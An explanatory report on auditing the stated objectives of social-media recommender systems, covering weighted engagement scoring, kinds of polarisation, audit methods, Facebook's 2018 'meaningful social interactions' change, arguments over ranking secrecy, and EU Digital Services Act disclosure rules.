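# Auditing the stated objectives of recommender systems and their link to polarisation

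## How feeds rank posts, what polarisation is and what an audit checks

A recommender system is software that selects items for a user and ranks them. On social media it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts people see when they open the app. Most large platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as how likely a user is to like, reply to, repost or click on a post, and how long they will spend viewing it. Critics suspect that this favours hostile political posts and so drives people apart. An audit tests such suspicions, and the platforms' descriptions of their feeds, against evidence.

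### The stages of a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its feed is easier to describe than most. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) explain in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that when a user opens the "For You" timeline, the software first collects about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from other accounts whose posts seem to fit the user's interests. Machine-learning models then predict how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each one, among other actions, and a formula combines the predictions into a single score per post. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that X's systems have flagged as unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

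Bekavac and Mayer trace one post through this process, a reply by a user with a blue checkmark, scored for someone who does not follow that user. The software pulls the reply, which must be less than 48 hours old, from a pool that merges about 35 sources. A model predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and the weighted sum of those predictions is the base score. The code then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the post is a reply, and by 0.75 again because it comes from outside the reader's network, which leaves about 56% of the base score. These are the defaults in the published code, and X can override them. If X has switched them on, four more filters remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

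Other platforms work in much the same way. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) describes a typical pipeline that starts with moderation and ends with re-ranking, where the platform breaks up runs of similar posts. A platform usually has more than one such pipeline. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) counts at least six YouTube features that recommend content, including the homepage, autoplay and the short-video section, each with its own development team and objectives. An auditor therefore has to start by specifying which recommender system to examine.

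### The scoring rule

In its simplest form the score is a sum:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ, added up over k = 1, 2, … K

S is the score of one post for one user. K is the number of actions the system predicts, and k indexes one action, such as a reply. The term pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will take action k on seeing the post, and wₖ is the ranking weight by which the platform multiplies that probability. Weights can be negative. An unofficial guide to X's 2026 code, hosted on Mintlify, gives the same formula, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

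The probabilities are usually small. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) puts the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The weights therefore matter a great deal, as a made-up example with two posts and two actions shows.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
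| Predicted chance of a like | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 1 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 10 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The order flips between the last two rows, even though the posts and the user are the same. Now suppose post B also has a 0.0002 chance of being reported, post A has no chance of being reported, and a report carries a weight of −100. Post B's score falls by 0.020 to 0.014, which puts post A back on top.

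The models learn the probabilities from data, while people at the company usually choose the weights, and they change them often. In his commentary on Twitter's 2023 code release, Narayanan noted that the company kept its weights separate from the code because it needed to adjust them frequently.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. It reports that the core of a real scoring rule is typically a weighted sum of this kind, but that the full rule often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. Some of the predictions have nothing to do with engagement. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual posts, and a model can predict a survey answer just as it predicts a like.

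Some systems don't use fixed weights. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes an alternative in which engineers write rules that give each past action a value, then train a neural network to predict that value directly. The training labels then reflect the platform's priorities, so an outsider would learn very little from a published list of weights.

### Four things that "objective" can mean

When someone says that a feed "optimises for" something, they may mean any of four things.

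The stated objective is what the company publicly says the feed is for. When Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" metric in 2018, it said it wanted to show more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands.

According to Narayanan's reconstruction from leaked documents, Facebook's scoring rule was a weighted sum of predicted interactions, in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, adjusted for how close the user was to the poster.

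Engineers also choose the targets on which they train the prediction models. YouTube's researchers explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or survey answers because they had orders of magnitude more data on views. When a model has several targets, engineers must also assign weights to balance them during training. These are separate from the scoring rule's weights, which "encode product-level preferences", according to *ReAlign* (2026), a paper on re-ranking models.

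Finally, the company uses metrics to decide whether to launch a change. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a team typically tries the change on a random group of users for a week or two and checks how it affects clicks, views and perhaps some measure of quality. The company judges whole teams by higher-level metrics that change more slowly, such as the number of daily users or revenue.

These four can differ. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an insider account of YouTube's system, explains that the ranking model learns to maximise a proxy reward built from what users do within a session, while the company cares about "north star" metrics that it can observe only in live use. The paper states that success on the proxy does not guarantee success on those metrics. It also describes language-model agents that propose changes to YouTube's models, including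 new definitions of the reward, and some of the agents' changes have already gone live. A training target could therefore now change much faster than any public description of it.

The gap was wider after Facebook's 2018 change. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach. Narayanan thinks the reshare weight is a likely reason, though he relies on leaked papers and says that engineers have little control over such effects. A company can sincerely want more contact between friends and still choose weights that produce something else.

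Companies may also weaken or drop a well-intended change because of the metrics they use to decide what to launch. Facebook once trained a model to demote posts that users considered "bad for the world". It worked, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version. The length of the test also matters. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. A team that judged the change on watch time after two weeks would probably have dropped it.

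The distinction came up in February 2026 at a trial over social media addiction. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that increasing engagement time on Instagram was not the company's goal, as Semafor's *Meta CEO testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reported. He had earlier told Congress that he gave the Instagram team no goals for increasing the time people spend. The plaintiff's lawyer pointed to internal "milestones" for daily use to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*. Reading the scoring rule would not settle this dispute, because it does not include company milestones.

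### Three kinds of polarisation

People also use "polarisation" to mean different things. Ideological polarisation is the distance between opinions. It grows when the two sides' views on taxes or immigration move apart, or when fewer people hold views in the middle. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people regard their own political side and how warmly they regard the other. Segregation of exposure is high when the two sides read different sources and few posts reach both.

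Different kinds of polarisation need not move together. Two neighbours can agree on most policies and still detest each other's party. A change to a feed can also reduce one kind of polarisation while increasing another. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter's feed, explored ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and partisan material and hostility towards the other side, but it also risked reinforcing echo chambers. Whether such a feed is "less polarising" depends on which kind of polarisation the auditor means.

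Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Say a Democrat gives Democrats 80 and Republicans 30. Her gap is 80 − 30 = 50 points. Some months later she gives 79 and 32, so her gap has shrunk by 3 points to 47. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average gap among Americans has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. A 3-point fall in that average would undo about five years of growth.

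To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the SD of the gap were 30 points, a fall of 3 points would be 0.1 SD. The gap would also have shrunk by 3 points if her rating of her own party had fallen from 80 to 77 and her rating of Republicans had stayed the same, so it helps to look at both ratings as well as the difference.

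Disagreement is not a harm in itself. Stray and colleagues call conflict a basic feature of democracy and see a problem when it hardens into loyalty to one's own group and hostility to the other. They cite work linking that hostility to political intolerance, lower social trust and weaker support for democratic norms, but acknowledge that other scholars find limited evidence that affective polarisation goes with support for undemocratic norms or political violence. Because of this dispute, a wider thermometer gap should be treated as evidence about feelings, and anyone claiming damage to democracy would need to measure that separately. Stray and colleagues measured support for partisan violence as a separate outcome in their own experiment.

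### What an audit is, and who does it

An algorithm audit is a planned investigation of how an algorithmic system behaves and what harm it may do. The idea comes from field experiments that social scientists ran to expose discrimination, according to *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025). An audit of a social media feed needs to check both whether the ranking does what the platform says it does and whether it makes people more divided. The two answers are independent, since a feed could do exactly what the company promises and still polarise its users.

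How much an auditor can see depends on who the auditor is. The company has access to everything, including its own experiments, but publishes little. As of 2023, Narayanan knew of only two published studies in which a major platform examined the effects of its own algorithms. A hired firm also gets inside access, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to undergo such an independent audit every year. Meßmer and Degeling warn that without concrete guidelines, these audits could turn into "audit-washing", where a platform uses an audit to legitimise what it was already doing. A regulator can demand explanations and documents. Outside researchers are the most independent, but they usually have the least access and often see only what the feed displays.

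The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) describes the first six methods below, which are all the methods it sets out. The last two below are experiments on live feeds.

- Code audit: auditors read the source code, or a plain-English version of it, to learn what the system optimises for.
- User survey: auditors ask people about their experience of the platform, and depend on their memories.
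- Scraping audit: a program clicks or scrolls through the site and records what appears.
- API audit: auditors request data through the platform's own programming interface, and get only what it offers.
- Sock-puppet audit: researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them.
- Crowd-sourced audit: real users record their own feeds, often with a browser extension, which tends to leave out phones.
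- Re-ranking experiment: researchers change the order or content of real users' feeds, at random, and compare the groups.
- Platform experiment: the company itself gives randomly chosen users a different feed, or exempts them from its changes for a year or so.

Reading source code is the rarest of these methods. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm-auditing studies in which only one inspected source code directly, and that study was not about a social media feed. The two experiments matter most for the question of polarisation because only they can show that a feed changed how people feel. Sock puppets have no opinions for a feed to change, and a survey alone cannot separate the feed's influence from everything else in a person's life.

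An audit starts with a question narrow enough to test. Meßmer and Degeling recommend writing it as a scenario that names who is affected, what the harm is, which part of the platform is involved and what might follow. "Does X polarise people?" is too vague, but an audit could test whether Americans who follow mostly one party's politicians see more hostile posts about the other party in the "For You" feed than in a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It could also test whether these users like the other party less after two months of using the "For You" feed.

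Next, the auditor obtains the platform's stated objective and whatever data the company releases voluntarily or by law, then the code, if there is any, and the weights. The auditor then measures what the feed shows against a baseline, such as the chronological feed. After that, the auditor runs or finds experiments on whether the feed changes attitudes and whether a different scoring rule would do better. The auditor reads the official audits and the company's own risk assessments last, when there are findings to compare them with.

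## Why a hidden objective makes harm hard to diagnose

Suppose an auditor opens a user's feed and finds that eight of the first twenty posts attack a political party. A scoring rule that rewards arguments would explain this, but so would at least four other causes. A fix for one cause may not affect the others.

### Five causes of the same feed

| Cause | What would be happening | What would help |
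|---|---|---|
| Reply-heavy weights | Hostile posts draw replies, and a reply counts for much more than a like | Lower the reply weight |
| Followed accounts | The user follows angry partisans, and the feed passes on what they post | Suggest other accounts to follow |
| Creators' supply | Politicians and publishers are posting more attacks | Change what earns creators an audience |
| Candidate stage | The software collects too many hostile posts from strangers before it ranks anything | Change where candidates come from |
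| Filters | The software misses abusive posts or fails to push them far enough down | Repair the filters |

The accounts a user follows can affect a feed's partisan skew more than the ranking does. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, set up 20 automated Twitter accounts before the 2022 US midterm elections. Each began by following one Senate candidate and followed more accounts every day. The researchers recorded the first 50 posts in each account's ranked and chronological feeds twice a day for about three weeks, and scored the posts' authors from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Among the 18 accounts with complete data, having a right-leaning network rather than a left-leaning one shifted the average author score by 1.54 points, while switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted it by 0.12.

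Those numbers measure partisan slant, and a feed can lean to one side without being hostile. The accounts never liked or replied to anything, so Twitter had little behaviour to use for personalisation, and the ranking might have mattered more for an active user. Twitter also helps shape a user's network, since half of the accounts grew theirs by following people it had suggested.

The candidate stage can produce different feeds under the same scoring rule. Messing (2023) explains in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that users who followed many accounts got about half of their candidate posts from those accounts. Users who followed few would soon run out of such posts, and Twitter would fill the gap with posts from accounts they didn't follow. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) separates this stage from ranking in a simulation with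 six artificial recommenders. Three rank all available posts, and the other three use the same ranking rules but put posts from followed accounts first. Outsiders studying a real platform can't switch off one stage this way.

Reading the posts isn't enough to tell why a feed selected them. Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, lets independent operators run their own feeds. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared 64,853 sets of posts with identical text across 250 of these feeds. In a third of the sets, the feed returned one copy and left out another. Copies by authors whose posts the feed had never returned before were more likely to be left out. None of the 304 post features the researchers checked could explain the difference in treatment.

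Filters can fail in ways that outsiders could easily misread. When Facebook's systems judged a post harmful, the company could cut its score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on leaked documents. A post with a score of a billion would still be at the top of the feed after its score was halved. Someone who saw it there might conclude that Facebook had no filter, or that the company wanted the post to spread.

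A remedy can also reduce one problem while worsening another. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with the profile of a real survey respondent. Half of each timeline came from followed accounts and half from popular posts by strangers. The simulated users mostly followed others on their own side, and the more partisan ones attracted slightly more followers. Showing strangers' posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Favouring posts with signs of empathy and reasoning weakened that link but concentrated attention further. These results are a reason to watch for such trade-offs, but not a forecast, because language models may not behave as people do.

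### What a ranking reveals about the weights

An outsider might hope to work out the weights from the order of the posts. This example uses two posts with invented probabilities and assumes the platform predicts only likes and replies.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score if a reply counts the same as a like | 0.11 | 0.07 |
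| Score if a reply counts 10 times as much | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Score if a reply counts 27 times as much | 0.37 | 0.85 |

The auditor sees post B above post A. If a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight r, then

0.04 + 0.03r > 0.10 + 0.01r

which simplifies to 0.02r > 0.06, or r > 3. The order shows that a reply counts for more than three likes, and nothing else. Ratios of 10 and 27 put the posts in the same order, although they describe quite different platforms.

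More pairs would narrow the range. Suppose post C has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post D has 0.05 and 0.02. Post D ranks higher only if r is above 15. If the auditor sees C above D, r must lie between 3 and 15, which rules out 27. With enough pairs, the auditor could get close to the true value.

But this works only if the auditor knows the probabilities, and the platform doesn't show them. If the model had given post B a 0.09 chance of a like instead of 0.04, perhaps because the reader is a fan of B's author, B would score 0.12 against A's 0.11 even with equal weights. Adjustments outside the weighted sum create the same problem. If the platform multiplies A's score by 0.75 because A comes from a stranger, B ranks first whenever r is above about 1.6. A real rule has many more actions and adjustments than this one, so many combinations of weights, probabilities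 and adjustments will fit any feed that an outsider records.

### How users and creators blur cause and effect

The problem gets worse over time because the model learns from how users respond to the posts it shows them. Say a feed shows a woman 20 hostile posts and 2 calm ones, and she replies to 4 of the hostile posts and neither of the calm ones. The model now predicts that she will reply to about one hostile post in five, and it has almost no evidence about calm posts. So it shows her more hostile ones, which produces more data of the same kind. After a few months, her record would look the same whether she had always enjoyed arguing or had picked up the habit from the feed.

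*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that when a recommender is trained on behaviour its own recommendations have influenced, users' behaviour becomes more alike without the recommendations becoming correspondingly more useful. This loop also distorts evaluation, because data gathered under one system favour systems that resemble it. A company that tests a calmer feed on records from its existing feed may therefore underrate the calmer one. Narayanan's commentary for the Knight First Amendment Institute makes a related point about code, that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

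Creators also adapt to what they believe the system rewards. Some pin an abusive comment to the top of the discussion to shame whoever wrote it. In interviews for *The Pin of Shame* (2025), creators often said they hoped the controversy would lead the algorithm to promote their content. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites earlier research in which creators who thought that algorithms favour provocation changed what they made, and some may turn to clickbait or conspiracy-themed posts. Even a platform that gives replies a low weight could fill up with hostile posts if creators wrongly believed that replies were heavily rewarded, and secrecy would be part of the cause.

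It is hard to tell whether the supply of angry videos or viewers' demand for them comes first. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) found that people whose ideology shifted towards extremes more consistently watched videos with high levels of anger and grievance. The paper suggests that creators supply emotional videos because viewers respond to them and YouTube rewards the response. That is plausible, but people who were already becoming more extreme might also have sought out angrier videos. A randomised trial could separate the two explanations by giving similar people different feeds.

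### Changes that outsiders cannot date

A finding about a feed applies to the version that researchers observed, and they often don't know when that version changed. Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook from 24 September to 23 December 2020, in which some users got a chronological feed and others kept the ranked one. They reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. But *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the ranked feed during the experiment. The changes aimed to limit false claims of voter fraud.

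Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Their definition of "untrustworthy" differs from the experiment's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a good part of the ranked feed's advantage may have come from emergency measures that Facebook later withdrew. Facebook had publicly said that it changed its algorithm at the time, but the researchers did not discuss this widely, according to an observer of the project quoted by Courthouse News. As of 2024, the public did not know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what they did.

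Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can run exactly the same test twice. Recommendations depend on what the user and everyone else did before. In July 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that its automated TikTok accounts soon received streams of similar videos. Finnish researchers repeated the test that December and found no such "rabbit hole", according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). TikTok may have changed, or different videos may have been available. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) notes similar conflicts across platforms, with some audits finding that recommendations radicalise users and others that they steer users towards mainstream material.

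Outsiders can sometimes use a sudden shift in engagement data to infer when a platform changed its algorithm. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) studied the Facebook pages of local parties across the United States in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*. In the first half of 2018, users shared local Democratic parties' posts 222,297 times and local Republican parties' posts 150,862 times. In the same months of 2019, they shared Republican posts 1,684,586 times and Democratic posts 800,659 times, as Kissell (2022) reports in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*. A statistical model dated the shift to autumn 2018. The midterm elections were held that autumn, but they would not easily explain why the jump appeared only on Facebook. Reuning said the team could not directly identify the effect of any algorithm change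 because Facebook is not open about its algorithm.

Knowing when engagement changed on X was not enough to establish why. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found a break in engagement around 13 July 2024, after which Elon Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the rise for other prominent accounts. Iyer (2024), in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*, notes that Musk, who owns X, endorsed Donald Trump that day. A gunman also shot at Trump that day. X's engineers may have boosted Musk's posts, but his sudden prominence in a huge news story could have caused much of the jump.

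### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" change

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed ranking shows how much an outsider can miss. That January, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would prioritise posts from friends and family and posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". The announcement did not include the ranking weights. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

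Mark Zuckerberg did not mention that Facebook also hoped its new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), would reverse a decline in comments, likes and reshares. These had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents.

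The leaked documents give these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Metz explains in the CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that "significant" meant at least about five different words, or a photo or video in a reshare or message. So a reshare earned the 30 points in Narayanan's reconstruction only if the user added something to it. The adjustment for closeness multiplied the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. The two news reports differ on replies to event invitations. Metz gives 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz give 5 for a simple reply and 30 for a "significant" one.

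With these values, four substantial comments add 120 points before the adjustment for closeness, more than a hundred likes would. The score is the same whether the commenters congratulate or insult the author. Four such insults from strangers would still add 36 points after the adjustment. Facebook had surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. But Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told CNN that there is no mention in the document of asking them about the content of the posts and comments.

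Outsiders could not know how Facebook weighted reactions. Merrill and Oremus report that in 2017, when an emoji reaction already counted as much as five likes, Facebook told the news site Mashable that it was weighting reactions just "a little more than likes". Even the leaks leave questions open. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as a measure of the change's success, while Merrill and Oremus describe the reaction values as part of the ranking. Hagey and Horwitz also report that time on the platform fell as predicted, but according to Metz, a 2019 research note recorded a rise in the time people spent looking at their feeds.

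In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain about the success of a post entitled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's milder posts struggled. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, so it had its own reason to complain, but Facebook's data scientists took the point seriously. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material was making angry voices louder. A memo that November reported that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for 13 other popular publishers and sites.

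In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported complaints from European political parties about a change to the news feed algorithm. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

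The Polish evidence is weaker than it first appears. The social media analyst Dominik Batorski studied the parties' public posts for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. He found that negative posts became more likely to get many shares after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, appeared to turn negative in 2015, after losing an election. The main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Batorski counted only official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happens elsewhere. It is also unclear which party gave Facebook the 80% estimate. Facebook's change may well have rewarded attacks, but some parties had other reasons to make them.

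Facebook gradually reduced the weight of an angry reaction in its ranking formula, from five likes in 2017 to four in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero from that September. According to Merrill and Oremus, company data scientists found that after the last cut, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before. At about the same time, Facebook raised "love" and "sad" reactions to two likes and stopped counting single-character comments, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from devaluing the angry reaction.

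In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts that it predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Staff wanted to extend this change to other topics. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but according to an internal memo he would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook's engagement metric. In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

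Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions" and wrote that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The company also said that engaging with friends and family on Facebook was better for people's well-being than the alternative, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021). In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and attributing false motives to staff. He argued that a company can study a proposed fix and reasonably decide that its drawbacks are too great.

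Stone was answering a much bigger charge than the one Facebook's own staff had made. They had written that the change had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, which could be true even if polarisation had mostly other causes. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, lawyers for Frances Haugen, the former product manager who leaked the documents, went further and told the US financial regulator that Facebook had misled investors by saying it prioritised meaningful interactions.

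### The case for secrecy

Platforms' main argument for secrecy is that people would exploit a published formula. Facebook has often said that it doesn't want to show people with bad intentions how to do this. But people also exploited the formula while its weights were secret. Until 2020, a comment consisting only of "yes" or a full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people who had discovered this often used such comments to push posts up the feed.

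In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study this problem mathematically for automated decisions such as credit scoring. In their model, people who don't know the rule still try to learn and game it. The "price of opacity" is the prediction error of a hidden rule minus that of a public one, when the designer has built both to resist gaming. If it is positive, secrecy makes the decisions less accurate. The paper gives a condition that guarantees this, but does not establish whether social media feeds meet it. In his commentary, Narayanan argues that platforms can detect gaming and make their systems more resistant to it, though he adds that this was harder for Twitter after it let so many engineers go.

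The argument for secrecy is strongest for the filters, because a spammer gains more from knowing which words trigger a filter than from knowing that replies count for more than likes. Twitter left much of its safety code out of its 2023 release, presumably for this reason, and Messing thought that some of what it did release might help scammers avoid detection.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep the weights secret. Messing describes the ranked feed as the core of Twitter's business, because engaging posts keep people logged in, so they see more advertisements and generate data for ad targeting. A rival could learn something from the weights, but only a limited amount, since according to Narayanan engagement-based systems follow a well-known template, and the trained models and user data would stay private.

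A more basic objection is that disclosure doesn't show effects. Doubling a post's score doesn't double its audience, which also depends on the other posts in each feed and on how early viewers react. Without the trained model and its data, it is hard to tell from the code why a particular post appeared, and X's January 2026 release apparently lacked the weights as well, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes. Even full access might not be enough. *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, reports that Facebook employees found the ranking too complex to understand, and that one regretted losing an internal tool that showed why a post ranked where it did.

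Partial disclosure would still narrow down the possible causes. Had Facebook published its point values in 2018, Peretti could have compared them with his own traffic figures, and the Polish parties could have checked whether the formula favoured attacks. Publishing the dates of major changes would also help, and would reveal much less. If a platform disclosed that it changed its ranking on 3 November, researchers could check whether an experiment had run across that date, while spammers would learn little they could use. Bagchi and colleagues ask platforms to disclose this kind of information consistently, and point out that researchers publicly register their experiments in advance while platforms don't register even significant changes to their algorithms.

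## Obtaining the platform's stated objective and the data to check it

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms in the EU to tell users how they rank posts, answer regulators' questions about ranking and give data to researchers. It does not require them to publish their ranking weights. An auditor therefore has to start from what the company says about its feed, turn that into a testable claim, and find data to test it with.

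### What platforms must disclose, and to whom

| Provision | Who gets the information | What the platform must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Everyone | The main parameters of its recommender systems, in plain language, and any options for changing them |
| Article 38 | Users | At least one option for each recommender system that works without profiling |
| Article 40(3) | Regulators | An explanation of how its algorithms are designed, how they work and how it tests them |
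| Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data for studying risks to society in the EU |
| Article 40(12) | Researchers who meet a shorter list of conditions | Data that anyone can already see on the platform |

Article 27 covers online platforms in general, but Articles 38 and 40 apply only to very large platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list, classing ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

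Under Article 27, the "main parameters" include at least the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, but the law doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the definitions of the term that companies gave their auditors. Snap defined it as the "primary factors determining output", and TikTok as "broad categories of signals", meaning information about the user, the content and the user's interactions. Google and X supplied no definition. TikTok could meet its own definition by saying that interactions matter, without saying whether a comment counts for more than a like.

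Companies revise these descriptions, and some have gone missing. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, reports that Facebook's page on the main parameters of its notifications appeared blank before an update on 24 March 2025. An auditor should save a dated copy of every relevant page before collecting any data.

Article 38 gives auditors a baseline feed without profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things about someone, such as their interests. The baseline feed could be chronological or could show everyone the same popular posts, so the auditor needs to find out which it is and make sure that the setting stays on. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed when a user closed the app or moved between its sections. The group also argued that the option without profiling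 was hard to find. On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the user's choice last. Fabbri describes the case as the first in which a court applied the DSA's rules on the transparency and control of recommender systems.

If the setting lapses halfway through a study, some of the "unprofiled" recordings will come from the profiled feed, and the two feeds will look more alike than they are. Researchers should log which feed is active each time they record. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, say that platforms should present the options equally and stop profiling users while the unprofiled option is on.

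The regulator can use Article 40(3) to get much more detailed answers, but the public may never see them. An outside auditor can still send findings to the regulator and suggest what to ask.

### What the companies say their feeds are for

X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube have described their feeds in similarly warm terms. In 2023 engineers at X, then called Twitter, wrote that the company aimed to deliver the best of what was happening in the world. Meta said the same year that its systems predict how valuable a post might be to a user, so that it can show more valuable posts sooner. TikTok said in 2020 that its For You feed delivers videos likely to interest each user. YouTube wrote in 2021 that it wanted to help people find videos they want to watch and that give them value.

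X's aim refers to events in the world, so an outsider could partly judge it without asking users. The other three aims depend on what a person finds interesting or valuable, which the companies mostly infer from behaviour. None of the four statements includes a number or another feed for comparison, and none mentions advertising, although all four companies sell it.

X also made a more precise claim when it published its code in 2023. According to Bekavac and Mayer, it said this would let outsiders "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Someone could test that by using the code to predict which of two posts a user will see first. If the predictions are right only about half the time, they are no better than chance and the claim is false.

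A company may have objectives that it leaves out of such statements. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a legal and economic analysis of the EU's Digital Markets Act, sorts possible objectives into 16 categories. The first is a benchmark, in which the platform recommends what an independent adviser would. The other 15 are reasons to depart from that benchmark.

| Group | Objectives |
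|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate value for the platform | Earning from third parties' sales; selling its own offers; extracting more from users; paid recommendations; creating space for advertising; learning users' preferences |
| Future value for the platform | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making users depend on its other services; preserving its position as a gateway |
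| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

Many of these concern shops and booking sites more than social media, but the list helps an auditor think of rival explanations. Suppose a platform shows fewer posts that link to other websites. The feed would look much the same whether the platform wanted to keep people on it (retention), make publishers rely on its own video player (closer to dependence), or reduce spam.

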